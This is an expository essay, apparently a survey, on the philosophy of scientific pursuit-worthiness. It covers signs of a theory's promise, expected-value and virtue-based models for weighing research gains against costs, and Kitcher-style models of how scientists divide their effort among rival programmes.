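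Formal indices do not depend on a theory's record, so they can be applied to new theories and do not require choosing a period over which to measure progress. An open question or an available measurement also gives a researcher a specific reason to expect further results, which is better than extrapolating a trend. But it is still just as hard to compare two theories when one has a striking analogy and the other a good experimental strategy. Fischer finds all these indices too abstract for choosing between particular projects.

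### Potential coherence and continental drift

In a 2014 paper that Fischer discusses at length, Šešelja and Straßer draw on the philosopher Laurence BonJour's account of justification. On this account, a set of beliefs is justified to the extent that it is coherent, meaning that its parts are consistent, many inferences connect them, and together they explain a good deal. Šešelja and Straßer propose that whether to accept a theory depends on its actual coherence, while whether to pursue it depends on its potential coherence. They compare a new theory to the first sketch for a realistic landscape painting. Nobody would hang the sketch beside finished paintings, but a viewer may already see that it could become as good as any of them.

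Their main case is Wegener's theory of continental drift, which Šešelja analysed with Erik Weber. Wegener proposed in the early twentieth century that all the continents had once formed a single landmass, then separated and moved through the ocean floor. This could explain why similar fossils occur on continents that are now far apart, and why the geological structures along one coast match those along another. One claim explained both facts, so the theory was coherent. It was also connected to physics and seismology, which might provide further support. Šešelja and Weber conclude that the theory was worth pursuing at the time.

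This fits with Laudan's view that it was irrational to accept the theory even in the 1930s. The main difficulty was the lack of a convincing force that could move continents. A theory with such a gap has low actual coherence, so Šešelja and Straßer also require programmatic character, meaning that the theory must come with methods for working on its problems systematically. Geologists had ways to investigate what might move a continent. After expeditions in the early 1930s, the Dutch geologist Vening Meinesz concluded that convection currents, slow movements of material driven by heat, must form inside the earth.

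Fischer raises two doubts about this requirement. First, BonJour's theory has no such requirement, so it is unclear whether this one is still a matter of epistemic justification. Second, it may conflict with the other requirements, because researchers have less freedom to change one part of a theory when its core hypotheses are closely connected. Fischer answers the first doubt with Fleisher's inquisitive reasons, which must promote inquiry in the right way but need not be evidence. Methods for working on a theory's problems guide researchers towards new knowledge, even though having them does not make the theory more probable. The second doubt points to a real drawback. Wegener's single claim explained so much that giving it up would have left very little of the theory, whereas researchers could have dropped a hypothesis from a less connected theory and kept the rest.

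Continental drift is also a favourable example for potential coherence, because everyone who now judges its promise knows that geologists later accepted a similar theory. A fair test would include theories that looked just as coherent but failed. Supersymmetry, Fischer's own example, may turn out to be one. In the standard model, the Higgs boson's mass seems to depend on an extremely delicate balance between the model's constants. According to the naturalness principle, a good theory should not need such fine adjustment. Supersymmetry adds a partner for every known particle, which could make the adjustment unnecessary.

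The principle thus gives physicists a reason to look for supersymmetry, and supersymmetry would explain why the standard model appears to violate the principle. Supporters took this fit as a further reason to pursue the research. Critics see an insecure principle and a repeatedly unconfirmed theory being used to support each other. Potential coherence cannot settle the dispute, because both sides agree that the two ideas fit together. Wegener's theory was in a better position in this respect, because it was connected to fossils and rocks that geologists had examined for other reasons.

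### What instruments can test

Naturalness also implied that new particles should appear at energies not far above the mass of the Higgs boson, where existing or planned colliders could find them. Much of the promise of supersymmetry therefore depended on what physicists expected those colliders to be able to detect. Fischer (2025), in *The Pursuitworthiness of Experiments*, argues that accounts of theory promise have generally not examined this dependence. Whitt, for example, counts a good experimental strategy as a sign of promise but says little about what makes one good.

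A theory can solve empirical problems only if someone can make the relevant observations. For example, with present technology, physicists would need a collider about ten million kilometres in size to reach the energies at which gravity should matter to particle collisions. A theory that makes predictions only at those energies may have excellent analogies and great potential coherence, but experimenters cannot yet test it. The same theory could become more promising if someone invented a different way to test it.

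King (2025), in *Experiment and the Pursuit of Ugly Models*, examines how this affects physicists' choice of models. The Large Hadron Collider, which found the Higgs boson, has revealed no particles beyond the standard model, and a successor may not collide protons at higher energies until the 2070s. Many of the remaining models are what King calls "ugly", meaning complicated, narrow or ad hoc. He thinks such a model can be worth pursuing if it offers a possible solution to an existing problem and is either easy to test with current instruments or radically new in its approach. The first condition excludes the flat-earth theory, which is easy to test but solves no existing problem.

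Repulsive gravity is King's clearest case of a model that was worth testing because the test was easy. Some physicists proposed that matter and antimatter repel each other, which might explain why the expansion of the universe is speeding up. The idea conflicts with general relativity, and few expected it to succeed. But physicists at CERN were already producing and trapping antihydrogen, the antimatter counterpart of hydrogen, so they could test the idea by opening the trap at the top and bottom and counting how many atoms escaped each way. With ordinary gravity, about 80 per cent should leave through the bottom. In 2023 the experimenters reported that antimatter falls, and put the probability that their data fitted repulsive gravity of normal strength at less than 10⁻¹⁵.

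King concludes that a model need not be very plausible if it is easy enough to test. His example supports this, but only because the antihydrogen was already available. Few people would have thought the hypothesis alone justified building the equipment. Ease of testing partly reflects how little effort and money the test takes, so it cannot show on its own that a theory has much to offer.

Another of King's cases concerns the electron and the heavier muon, which differ only in mass according to the standard model. From 2015, measurements at CERN suggested that certain particle decays produced electrons more often than muons. The discrepancy reached three standard deviations, short of the five that particle physicists require for a discovery. Theorists proposed models to explain it, most of which fitted little other data, and by 2023 better analyses agreed with the standard model. King says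 that Laudan's rate of progress for such models is effectively zero, since each would solve one problem and create others. He still thinks they were worth working on while the anomaly lasted. If he is right, a theory can be worth pursuing without a high rate of progress, though Laudan had claimed only that a high rate was sufficient.

Physicists who choose models for their testability risk neglecting ideas that current instruments can't test. King's other feature, radical novelty, partly offsets this risk because it can justify work on such ideas. His example is the relaxion, a hypothetical particle that three physicists proposed in 2015. Its field would have changed slowly in the early universe and stopped when the Higgs mass was small, so the mass would not need fine adjustment. In its simplest form, the proposal requires the early universe to have grown by a factor of about 2.7 roughly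 10³³ times in a row, while most cosmological models need 50 or 60 such steps. Physicists found the mechanism interesting enough to develop many variants, several of which need fewer steps.

Novelty is a weak sign by itself. King admits that the most radically new ideas are probably very unlikely, and he offers no way to measure how new an idea is. He also thinks the right signs depend on the state of the field. Thirty years ago, when simple and general theories still made untested predictions that experiments could check, supersymmetry would have been the better choice for many physicists. Now that searches have excluded its simplest versions, its supporters have to examine the remaining ones. In a 2018 survey of a more complicated version, about 2,500 of 25 million combinations of values were still compatible with the data.

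Other philosophers put more weight on general virtues, such as simplicity and explanatory power, which can also measure a theory's benefits and drawbacks. *The Virtues of Pursuit-Worthy Speculation* (Wolf and Duerr 2023) uses them to explain why cosmologists took up the theory of cosmic inflation some twenty years before observations favoured it. The theory holds that the early universe went through a burst of rapid expansion. Some signs apply only within one field. For example, physicists expect quantum theories to give the same results as older physics for large systems, so they can judge a new proposal partly by whether it seems able to do this.

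### The promise of an experiment

If a theory's promise depends on the experiments available, someone also has to judge which experiments are promising. Fischer gives three reasons why this judgment cannot rest only on whether the theory under test is worth testing. Researchers can usually investigate the same question in several ways, and agreeing on the question does not settle which to use. One facility may serve many questions, none of which would justify it alone. And successful experiments raise questions that no theorist had asked.

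In *Scientific Promise*, Fischer lists features that make an experiment likely to add to knowledge: a clear signal against background noise, precise results, observations that require few doubtful assumptions, and sensitivity to a broad range of conditions. The last is especially useful when nobody knows what to expect. In 1967, radio astronomers discovered pulsars, stars that emit regular pulses, partly because their recorders could register unusually rapid changes. A very precise experiment may lack this breadth. Fermilab's recent measurement of the muon's magnetism was more precise than any before it, but its only purpose was to determine that one number.

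Other features, such as simplicity and continuity with earlier experiments, keep costs down. The engineer Stephen Myers compares two colliders that competed around 1990. Stanford's was the first collider to accelerate particles along a straight line, and its builders took a long time to get enough collisions. CERN's was circular, like many before it, and soon overtook Stanford's. Myers uses the comparison to argue for another circular collider at CERN, and two machines are too few to tell how much of the difference was due to experience. Still, the comparison shows how a new experiment can have a track record even when the theory it tests has none.

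An experiment is most promising when scientists will learn something important whatever the result. Before the Large Hadron Collider started running, physicists had strong theoretical reasons to expect that it would find either the Higgs boson or some other new phenomenon. Without one or the other, their calculations for high-energy collisions would have given impossible probabilities. According to King, physicists have no widely accepted argument that the collider's proposed successor can reach anything new, so its supporters must rely more on the breadth of what it could explore.

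Each of these signs requires different knowledge, and each can mislead in its own way.

| Sign of promise | What one needs to know | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Rate of progress | How many problems each tradition solved, over what period and with how many workers | New theories have no rate; trends change; people count problems differently |
| Proven fertility and Whitt's historical indices | How the theory has developed and dealt with difficulties | New theories have no history, and an old theory may have little left to offer |
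| Untested fertility | What the theory could still explain, unify or open up | McMullin gives no method for estimating it |
| A good analogy | A well-understood base domain and an exact mapping to the target | The target may differ in a way that matters, or researchers may have used up the open questions |
| An experimental strategy | The evidence for its auxiliary hypotheses and what the available devices can measure | A false assumption can distort every result |
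| Potential coherence | What the core claims could explain and how they connect with other fields | Two doubtful ideas may support only each other |
| Easy testability | The theory's definite predictions and the reach of existing instruments | It draws effort towards whatever is easy to test |
| Radical novelty | Which approaches people have already tried on the problem | Most radically new ideas are very unlikely, and novelty has no scale |
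| A promising experiment | Its precision, breadth, cost and links with earlier work | Precision can conflict with breadth, and experiments in different fields are hard to compare |

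## Weighing expected gains against costs

Someone choosing between research projects has to weigh what each might teach against the resources it would take. A theory with several signs of promise may take too much work to be worth pursuing, while one with almost none may deserve a test that takes an afternoon. The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce (1839–1914) called this the economy of research and thought that nothing else mattered in choosing what to test. *How deep learning can justify pursuit, and why it matters* (Curtis-Trudel, Roe and Voudouris, 2025) quotes his remark that hypotheses "inundate us in an overwhelming flood", while testing any one of them takes a great deal of time, energy and money. People also lose the other ideas they could have had with those resources, which economists call the opportunity cost.

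Peirce had worked as a government-funded earth scientist. Fischer cites a 2026 article by Alisa Bokulich and Matthew Brewer, who argue that Peirce's economy of research was about which data to collect, not which theories to pursue. If so, later philosophers have applied it to a harder problem. It is fairly easy to work out how much one more measurement will improve an average, but much harder to say how much anyone will learn from a new theory.

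Duerr and Fischer think that weighing costs and benefits is still a better guide than Laudan's rate of progress. Their example is general relativity, which stagnated between about 1925 and 1955 and then revived. The theory did badly in those years by Laudan's measure, which doesn't account for how few people were working on it. A physicist could instead have asked what more work would yield. But the revival is evidence only in hindsight, and does not show that anyone in 1940 could have answered that question.

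### Expected value minus expected cost

In 2015 Nyrup published a simple model of what researchers can expect to learn from pursuing a hypothesis. Curtis-Trudel and colleagues start from this model and add costs. They assume that pursuit ends in one of three ways: researchers accept the hypothesis, reject it or remain agnostic. The expected epistemic value of pursuing a hypothesis H is then

EEV(p(H)) = EV(a(H)) × Pr(a(H) | p(H)) + EV(r(H)) × Pr(r(H) | p(H)) + EV(ag(H)) × Pr(ag(H) | p(H)),

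the expected practical cost is

EPC(p(H)) = PC(a(H)) × Pr(a(H) | p(H)) + PC(r(H)) × Pr(r(H) | p(H)) + PC(ag(H)) × Pr(ag(H) | p(H)),

and the pursuit-worthiness of H is the difference between them:

PW(H) = EEV(p(H)) − EPC(p(H)).

Here p(H) is the decision to pursue H, and a(H), r(H) and ag(H) are the outcomes in which researchers accept H, reject it, or remain agnostic about it. EV is the epistemic value of an outcome, meaning how much it would contribute to what the researchers want to know, and PC is the practical cost of reaching it. Pr(a(H) | p(H)) is the probability that researchers will accept H if they pursue it. The probabilities of the other two outcomes are defined the same way, and the three add up to 1.

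The work needed to test a hypothesis can depend on the outcome, because the hypothesis may be easy to establish if it is true but hard to refute if it is false. For instance, a single sighting would show that a rare animal survives in a forest, but years of searching might not show that it has died out.

The probability that researchers will accept H if they pursue it differs from the probability that H is true. A physicist may be almost certain of string theory, but if no experiment can reach the relevant energies, experimenters will probably be unable to confirm it even if it is true. Conversely, researchers may accept a false theory because of misleading evidence.

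Curtis-Trudel and colleagues apply the model to hypotheses, models and theories, but not to research programmes. One can extend it to a programme by taking "rejection" to mean that researchers learn enough to give the programme up. Rejection in this sense is less precise than refuting a hypothesis, since a programme can survive the failure of many of its theories.

### A likely success and a long shot

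Suppose the values and costs of two programmes are measured in the same arbitrary units. Programme A will probably succeed, but its success would teach researchers only a moderate amount. Success in Programme B would be worth ten times as much, but B will probably fail.

| | Programme A | Programme B |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance (chance × value) | 0.7 × 10 = 7 | 0.1 × 100 = 10 |
| Rejection | 0.2 × 5 = 1 | 0.5 × 5 = 2.5 |
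| No verdict | 0.1 × 0 = 0 | 0.4 × 0 = 0 |
| Expected epistemic value | 8 | 12.5 |
| Cost | 5 | 4 |
| Pursuit-worthiness | 3 | 8.5 |

B has a much higher expected net gain than A, although there is a 90 per cent chance that nobody will end up accepting it. If the 2.5 units from rejection stay fixed, the two programmes are equal when 100 × p + 2.5 − 4 = 3, where p is B's chance of acceptance. B therefore stays ahead as long as that chance is above 4.5 per cent.

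This gives the individual scientist an answer to the problem of innovation, which Laudan's later work did not. She can think that A is better supported by every standard she holds and still have a reason to work on B for the sake of knowledge. B doesn't need a record of solved problems either. She needs only some grounds for thinking that B's chance of success is above 4.5 per cent and that its success would be worth about 100, though in practice those grounds may be hard to find.

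### Mistakes and improbable hypotheses

The three-outcome model does not distinguish between accepting a true hypothesis and accepting a false one. In his thesis, Nyrup therefore splits each outcome in two, according to whether the hypothesis is true. Accepting a truth is better than suspending judgment, which is better than rejecting a truth, and for falsehoods the order is reversed. This can change the result. Suppose A's 70% chance of acceptance consists of a 60% chance of accepting a truth and a 10% chance of accepting a falsehood, and that accepting a falsehood is worth −20. The acceptance term is then 0.6 × 10 − 0.1 × 20 = 4 instead of 7, and A's total drops from 3 to 0.

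The fuller model can also represent Peirce's surprising claim that a hypothesis's improbability is sometimes a reason to test it. He had in mind a hypothesis that "promises not to detain us long, unless it be true". Suppose that correctly accepting a hypothesis is worth 10 and correctly rejecting it is worth 4. The available tests have a 20 per cent chance of showing that it is true if it is, and a 90 per cent chance of showing that it is false if it is. They never give a wrong result. For a hypothesis with an even chance of being true, the expected gain is 0.5 × 0.2 × 10 + 0.5 × 0.9 × 4 = 2.8. For one with a 5 per cent chance, it rises to 0.05 × 0.2 × 10 + 0.95 × 0.9 × 4 = 3.52.

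If Peirce is right, a reason against believing the hypothesis is, in this case, a reason to work on it. That would be a problem for reductionists, who hold that reasons for pursuit are weak reasons for acceptance. But the comparison assumes that a rejection is worth 4 in both cases. We usually learn less from refuting something almost nobody believed than from refuting a serious contender, so the effect will often be smaller than calculated here, or vanish.

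### Finding out early

B's weakest point is the 40 per cent chance of spending 4 units without reaching a verdict. Suppose researchers can spend the first unit on a pilot, a small preliminary study that reveals whether the full programme would reach a verdict. If it wouldn't, they stop after 1 unit; otherwise they spend all 4. The expected cost is then 0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × 1 = 2.8, and B's total rises from 8.5 to 12.5 − 2.8 = 9.7.

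The pilot does not make B more likely to succeed. It is valuable only because researchers will act on the result, and if they would carry on regardless, the expected cost is still 4. A pilot can be worth running even when it contributes nothing to the main work. If it cost 1 unit on top of the usual 4, the expected cost would be 1 + 0.6 × 4 = 3.4 and the total would be 9.1. The pilot would be worth running if it cost less than 1.6 units, the expected saving from a 40 per cent chance of avoiding the usual 4.

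Real pilots can give wrong results, and when a programme is unlikely to succeed, the more serious error is to stop it when it would have worked. If the one-unit pilot wrongly predicted "no verdict" in more than about 11 per cent of the cases in which B would have reached a verdict, researchers would do better to skip the pilot. Stopping a programme after a missed milestone carries the same risk.

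### When every result is worth having

Rejecting B would be worth only 5, so nearly all of B's appeal depends on an unlikely success. Some projects avoid this problem because researchers would learn a lot either way. Peirce compared choosing a hypothesis with the game of twenty questions, where the best question rules out as many possibilities as it can, whether the answer is yes or no.

Physicists call an argument that a project has this property a "no-lose" theorem. The best-known example is the argument that the Large Hadron Collider would find either the Higgs boson or some other new phenomenon. In terms of the formula, acceptance and rejection both had a high value, and the chance of no verdict was small. If, to use invented numbers, finding the boson were worth 50, ruling it out were worth 60, and the chance of an inconclusive result were 5 per cent, the expected epistemic value would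 lie between 0.95 × 50 = 47.5 and 0.95 × 60 = 57, however probable the boson was. Physicists who disagreed about whether the boson existed could therefore still agree that the search was worthwhile.

Such an argument guarantees that physicists will learn something, but not that what they learn will be worth several billion dollars. The guarantee also holds only if the theory behind it is correct and the machine works as planned. Without such an argument, as with the collider's proposed successor, physicists have to estimate how likely a discovery is, because if the machine found nothing, they would not know whether there was nothing to find or the next particle was just beyond its range.

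### Making a theory cheaper to pursue

A project also becomes more worth pursuing if it requires fewer resources, even when its chance of success stays the same. In a 2020 paper that Fischer discusses, Nyrup uses this to explain why analogies are useful. Before scientists can explain things with a model, they have to learn how to work with it, a skill Nyrup calls "understanding-with". An analogy lets them carry this skill over from a field where people already have it. The case study in his thesis is the liquid-drop model of the atomic nucleus. By treating the nucleus as a drop of liquid, physicists could use what they already knew about drops, such as the effect of surface tension.

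If an analogy cut the cost of B from 4 units to 3, B's total would rise from 8.5 to 9.5, though its core claims would be no more likely to be true. This helps explain why an analogy can be a good reason to work on a theory but a poor reason to believe it, which Whitt's four conditions for a powerful analogy do not explain. Lower cost is only part of the explanation, since Rutherford's comparison of the atom with the solar system also increased the expected gain by suggesting new things to look for.

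Existing equipment also lowers costs, as it did for the test of repulsive gravity. In the 1980s some physicists proposed a "fifth force", about one per cent as strong as gravity and with a range of around a hundred metres. By the end of 1990, physicists regarded the hypothesis as refuted. Nyrup reports, from a case study by Allan Franklin, that some experimenters continued even though they did not expect to find the force. They did so because the apparatus was already running, the work might improve their techniques, and the same measurements could test other possible departures from Newton's law.

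A cheaper method can change which projects should be funded without making any of them more valuable. Curtis-Trudel and colleagues have in mind AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins in seconds, where experiments can take weeks or months. Suppose there are eight programmes like A, and a new method cuts the cost of each from 5 units to 0.5. Each now has a total of 7.5, still less than B's 8.5. But the 4 units that B requires would fund all eight, for a combined total of 60.

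### Three doubts about the sum

To subtract cost from epistemic value, one has to express both in the same unit, and nobody knows how many dollars an explanation of dark matter is worth. B is better than A at any exchange rate between knowledge and money, because it has the higher expected value and the lower cost. But if B cost 8 units instead of 4, it would be better only if a unit of cost were worth less than 1.5 units of knowledge, and nobody knows the exchange rate. Fischer accepts this limit. The economic approach gives clear advice when two projects have equal costs or equal expected gains, but it is harder to apply when one project offers more and costs more.

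Nyrup, who also doubts that knowledge and money are commensurable, considers two ways around the problem. The first is to divide expected value by cost, which gives 8/5 = 1.6 for A and 12.5/4 = 3.125 for B. But if one measures value as the expected change from the current state of knowledge, projects that are more likely to mislead than to inform can have a negative value. A project worth −2 scores −2 if it costs 1 unit and −0.5 if it costs 4, so wasting money on it would improve its rank. The second, which he prefers, is to fix the budget and find the set of projects it can buy with the highest expected epistemic value. This works for a funder who has already received the money, but it does not help a government decide whether to spend that money on a collider or on hospitals. Nyrup also admits that it does not make cost part of a comparison between two single hypotheses.

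Researchers also can't list every outcome in advance. The theory they end up accepting may not be the one they set out to develop. Copernicus's theory had the planets moving in combinations of circles, but astronomers later accepted Kepler's system of ellipses. Nyrup notes that his simple model has no outcome in which people work on a hypothesis they know to be false and turn it into a better one. One could add such outcomes, and by-products such as new techniques, but only those that somebody has thought of. Nyrup also warns that the mathematics can make "vague and rough estimates" of the probabilities look precise, and he does not claim that scientists would do better by trying to maximise expected value.

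Another difficulty is that a large imagined payoff can dominate the estimate. Of B's expected epistemic value of 12.5, 10 units come from a 10 per cent chance of something worth 100. If B's supporters claim success would be worth 1,000, the break-even chance falls from 4.5 per cent to 0.45 per cent, and if they claim 10,000, it falls to 0.045 per cent. Nobody has evidence about an untried theory that could distinguish between chances this small. Anyone can therefore make a programme look worth pursuing by claiming a larger payoff, and critics have no observations with which to refute the estimate. A funder who picks the highest total from a hundred proposals makes the problem worse, because proposals with inflated estimates are more likely to come top.

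It helps to work with ranges. If B's chance of acceptance is between 1 and 10 per cent, and success would be worth 30 to 100, its total could be anywhere from −1.2 (0.3 + 2.5 − 4) to 8.5 (10 + 2.5 − 4). A's total of 3 falls inside that range, so we cannot tell from these figures which is better. Better evidence about B's chances could change the decision, but a more exact estimate of its cost probably could not.

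### Comparing virtues instead of calculating

Duerr and Fischer keep Peirce's idea of weighing costs against benefits but give up the calculation. On their "virtue-economic account", an evaluator compares ideas by the theoretical virtues they have or could plausibly come to have. Benefits include accuracy, explanatory power, unification of separate phenomena, and coherence with the rest of science. Even an idea that fails can bring indirect benefits, such as a better method of calculation. Some virtues reduce costs by making an idea easier to work with. For example, simple mathematics saves effort, and so do links with established theories, whose results researchers can reuse.

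The evaluator has to decide how much each virtue matters. Duerr and Fischer call the list of virtues and weights a "virtue matrix". To keep it from being arbitrary, they require the evaluator to check it against exemplars, which are scientific achievements she considers outstanding, such as Bohr's model of the atom or the theory of relativity, and against her general view of what science is and how it should work. If her weights would rank a great achievement below a mediocre rival, she has to change the weights or reconsider the achievement. She keeps adjusting until all three fit together, a procedure philosophers call reflective equilibrium.

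Two careful evaluators can still disagree. Einstein and Bohr both accepted that quantum mechanics made accurate predictions. Einstein rejected it because he thought it fitted badly with the rest of physics and lacked internal coherence, while Bohr denied that it had either fault. Duerr and Fischer see such disagreement as rational and useful, since it leads people to explore different ideas. They also require that an evaluator know the science well and be impartial, and they think that funding agencies can find referees who meet both requirements well enough. That may be optimistic, because the people who know a theory best have often spent their careers on it, and Rovelli complained that such people find it hard to give the theory up.

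Their account deals quite well with unknown outcomes. An evaluator can judge that an idea is likely to be fertile without listing what it will lead to or claiming to know the exact probability. Virtues are also easier to argue about than an invented number. If someone claims that B would unify two fields, a critic can ask which phenomena it would connect and how.

Duerr and Fischer say that their account needs no universal measure of gains and costs, but the costs they weigh are the mental efforts of an idealised scientist. Curtis-Trudel and colleagues object that this leaves out time, money and equipment. Duerr and Fischer leave for future work the question of how material costs should count against epistemic benefits. So they can compare two theories that a physicist might develop at her desk, but they have not shown how to decide whether a new collider is worth its price.

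Giving up numbers also doesn't prevent a grand promise from dominating the comparison. An evaluator who ranks unification above simplicity still has to decide whether a small chance of unifying a great deal is better than a good chance of unifying a little, as in the choice between A and B. Duerr and Fischer say that she should consider how likely an idea is to realise its virtues, and to what extent, but they leave this to her judgment. She may judge well, but she may also be as impressed by a grand promise as someone who writes 10,000 into the formula, and others will find this harder to notice without figures. It would be safer to use both methods, comparing virtues to decide what success would be worth and then working out how likely success would have to be to justify pursuing the idea.

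The exemplars are another weakness because, like continental drift, they are all successes. An evaluator also needs to know how many failed theories once looked just as good. A young field has few achievements that everyone admires, so an evaluator there has little to test her weights against.

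## Dividing effort among rival programmes

How much a researcher can add to a programme depends partly on how many people already work on it. If a hundred people are testing the most likely theory, another researcher may add almost nothing, and she might do more good working on a theory that she and her colleagues think less likely. A community can therefore have a better chance of solving a problem if some members work on an approach that most of them expect to fail.

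Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, imagines a day in 1787, when chemists were choosing between Lavoisier's new chemistry and the older theory that burning things release a substance called phlogiston. The evidence favours phlogiston by 0.51 to 0.49 until noon, when an experiment reverses the figures. If every chemist worked on the theory the evidence favoured, they would all work on phlogiston in the morning and all on the new chemistry soon after noon. Anyone directing the research would want some chemists working on each theory throughout.

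Kitcher also mentions real holdouts. Joseph Priestley was still defending phlogiston in the 1790s, and the geologist Alexander du Toit kept developing Wegener's theory of continental drift in the 1920s and 1930s, when the physics seemed to rule it out. Kitcher thinks each community was better off for this, even if the men were being unreasonable. Priestley is the fairer example, because his theory failed. Keeping a few people on it still took little of the community's effort and guarded against the possibility that everyone else was wrong.

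Laudan's distinction shows how all the chemists can accept the better-supported theory while some of them pursue its rival. Kitcher replies that this does not solve the puzzle, because it does not explain why any one chemist should pursue the rival. He argues that if a chemist wants true beliefs for herself, she should also work on the theory more likely to be true, because work on a false theory tends to lead to more false beliefs. The other choice begins to look rational only when she considers what her colleagues are doing. This is too strong as a general claim, since even a lone researcher can be justified in pursuing a less likely theory if success would be very valuable or the theory can be tested quickly. But Kitcher is right about approaches that require the same resources and aim at the same result, and those are the cases he models.

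### Kitcher's model

In his main example, chemists want to know the structure of an important molecule. They can work it out from X-ray photographs, or they can guess and build models. Any one chemist is more likely to succeed with X-rays, so they all use X-rays, and if only guesswork would have succeeded, they never find the structure. Kitcher supposes that a method's chance of success rises with the number of people using it, quickly at first and then more slowly. One of his formulas for this is

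P(n) = p(1 − e^(−kn)),

where n is the number of workers, p is the chance of success with unlimited workers, and k measures how quickly extra workers help.

Suppose 20 researchers can choose between two programmes that aim to answer the same question and succeed or fail independently. With n researchers working on it, the favourite has a 0.8(1 − e^(−0.3n)) chance of success, and the outsider has a 0.3(1 − e^(−0.3n)) chance. The first person to work on the favourite gives it a 20.7 per cent chance of success, but the twentieth adds less than a tenth of a percentage point. If the twentieth were instead the first to work on the outsider, she would give it a 7.8 per cent chance.

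| Workers on the favourite | Workers on the outsider | Favourite succeeds | Outsider succeeds | At least one succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 79.8% | 0% | 79.8% |
| 19 | 1 | 79.7% | 7.8% | 81.3% |
| 14 | 6 | 78.8% | 25.0% | 84.1% |
| 10 | 10 | 76.0% | 28.5% | 82.9% |
| 0 | 20 | 0% | 29.9% | 29.9% |

The best split is 14 people on the favourite and 6 on its rival, where the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − 0.788) × (1 − 0.250) = 0.841. Losing six people lowers the favourite's chance of success by only one percentage point.

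Kitcher's own calculation assumes that the two methods cannot both succeed, which simplifies the algebra. The long-run chances p₁ and p₂ must then add up to less than 1, which rules out 0.8 and 0.3. On his assumption, the best number of workers for the stronger method, out of N in total, is

n = (kN + ln p₁ − ln p₂)/2k,

and it is best to divide the workers whenever ln p₁ − ln p₂ < kN. Division therefore makes sense when there are many workers, when extra workers help quickly, or when the two methods have similar prospects.

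How much the outsider adds also depends on whether it can succeed where the favourite fails. Suppose the favourite has a 0.8 chance of being workable and the outsider a 0.3 chance, and that n people using a workable approach find the answer with probability 1 − e^(−0.3n). If all 20 people work on the favourite, the chance of success is 79.8 per cent regardless of how the two approaches' prospects are related, but the best split depends on how likely the outsider is to be workable when the favourite is not.

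| How the approaches are related | Chance that both can work | Best split | At least one succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 24% | 14 and 6 | 84.1% |
| They overlap as little as possible | 10% | 12 and 8 | 96.2% |
| The outsider can work only if the favourite can | 30% | 20 and 0 | 79.8% |

If a less favoured programme could succeed only where the favourite would also succeed, it provides no insurance against the favourite's failure. Even a field with a dozen programmes can be at high risk of failure if they all rely on the same doubtful assumption.

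When the choice is between theories, there is also a risk that everyone will develop a false one. Kitcher considers two theories, one of which must be true, with probabilities q₁ and q₂. If everyone works on the likelier theory, the community gains u₁ if it is true and loses u₁ if it is false. If enough people work on each, the true theory overcomes its present difficulties with probability p, and settling the question this way is worth the smaller amount u₂. Dividing the work is better when

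pu₂ > (q₁ − q₂)u₁.

If p is 0.5, u₁ is 10 and u₂ is 6, the left side is 3, so dividing effort is better as long as the likelier theory's probability is below 0.65. This calculation assumes that a theory that overcomes all its difficulties is true, an assumption Kitcher himself calls very optimistic.

### Competing for credit

Scientists seldom have a director who assigns them to programmes. *New Approaches to the Division of Cognitive Labor* describes their coordination as neither planned nor explicit. Kitcher suggests that ambition can help divide scientists among programmes, as a director would. He imagines scientists who care only about winning a prize, and assumes that everyone on a successful programme is equally likely to win it. Each scientist's chance of winning is then the programme's chance of success divided by the number of people working on it.

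Suppose all 20 researchers start on the favourite, and each programme has its own prize. Each researcher has a 4.0 per cent chance of winning, but anyone who moves alone to the outsider has a 7.8 per cent chance, so researchers move until there are four on the outsider. A fifth would reduce her own chance from 5.0 to 4.7 per cent by moving, so she stays. With 16 on the favourite and 4 on the outsider, the chance that at least one programme succeeds is 83.7 per cent, almost as good as under the best split, though none of the researchers was trying to help the community.

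This works less well when a programme needs several workers before it has much chance of success. Kitcher's second formula covers such cases. As workers join, the chance of success rises slowly, then quickly, then levels off. Suppose each programme needs five workers to reach its full chance of 0.8 or 0.3. Someone who left the favourite by herself would have only a 3.1 per cent chance of the prize, compared with 4 per cent if she stayed, so nobody leaves. If two left together, each would have a 5.3 per cent chance, and others would gain by following until five had moved. The community's chance of success would then have risen from 80 to 86 per cent. Kitcher concludes that laboratory heads can help by taking their staff with them when they change direction.

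Michael Strevens, in *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science* (2003), applies similar reasoning to the way science actually gives credit. Under the priority rule, the first person to make a discovery gets nearly all the recognition, however close the others were. Strevens argues that this suits research in which making the same discovery again brings society little further benefit. Romero's *Novelty vs. Replicability* (2017) explains the argument this way: scientists favour promising programmes more strongly when coming second earns nothing, but some still choose weaker programmes where they have less competition. Strevens thinks the resulting division is roughly the best for society.

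In the 20-researcher example, the priority rule draws slightly too many researchers to the favourite. Suppose that only the first programme to succeed wins a prize, and that if both succeed, either is equally likely to have been first. The researchers then settle at 18 and 2, with an 82.4 per cent chance of success. This is better than if everyone joined the favourite, but worse than the 83.7 per cent they reached when each programme had its own prize. The example uses Kitcher's equal shares and Strevens claims only a rough optimum, so it does not refute him, but it shows that the rule's benefit depends on the numbers. In *Herding and the quest for credit*, Strevens (2013) later examined ways in which the rule might fail.

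Romero's own objection is that the first discovery benefits society only if it is correct, and journals award credit before anyone has repeated the experiment. He cites a project that replicated only about 39 per cent of published findings in psychology. Scientists at the biotechnology firm Amgen could replicate only 11 per cent of 53 landmark papers in cancer research, and other researchers had cited the papers that failed to replicate about as often as those that succeeded. Competition for priority may therefore spread scientists well over new projects but leave too few checking results. An 84.1 per cent chance that some programme will claim success is also less valuable than it looks if some apparent successes are false.

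### Stubbornness and slow news

The researchers in Kitcher's model know each programme's chances of success. In *The communication structure of epistemic communities*, Kevin Zollman (2007) used a model from economics to study communities that have to learn them. Each scientist repeatedly chooses between options, such as two medical treatments, without knowing which is better. She uses the one she thinks best, sees her own results and those of the colleagues she is in touch with, and revises her opinion. In Zollman's simulations, communities were sometimes more reliable when their members knew less about one another's results, although they took longer to reach a conclusion.

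Suppose an old treatment cures half of all patients and a new one cures 60 per cent. In a trial of ten patients, the new treatment will cure four or fewer about 17 per cent of the time. If every doctor hears of such a result at once and abandons the new treatment, nobody collects the evidence that would correct the mistake. If only some doctors hear of it, the others keep using the new treatment, and their better results eventually spread.

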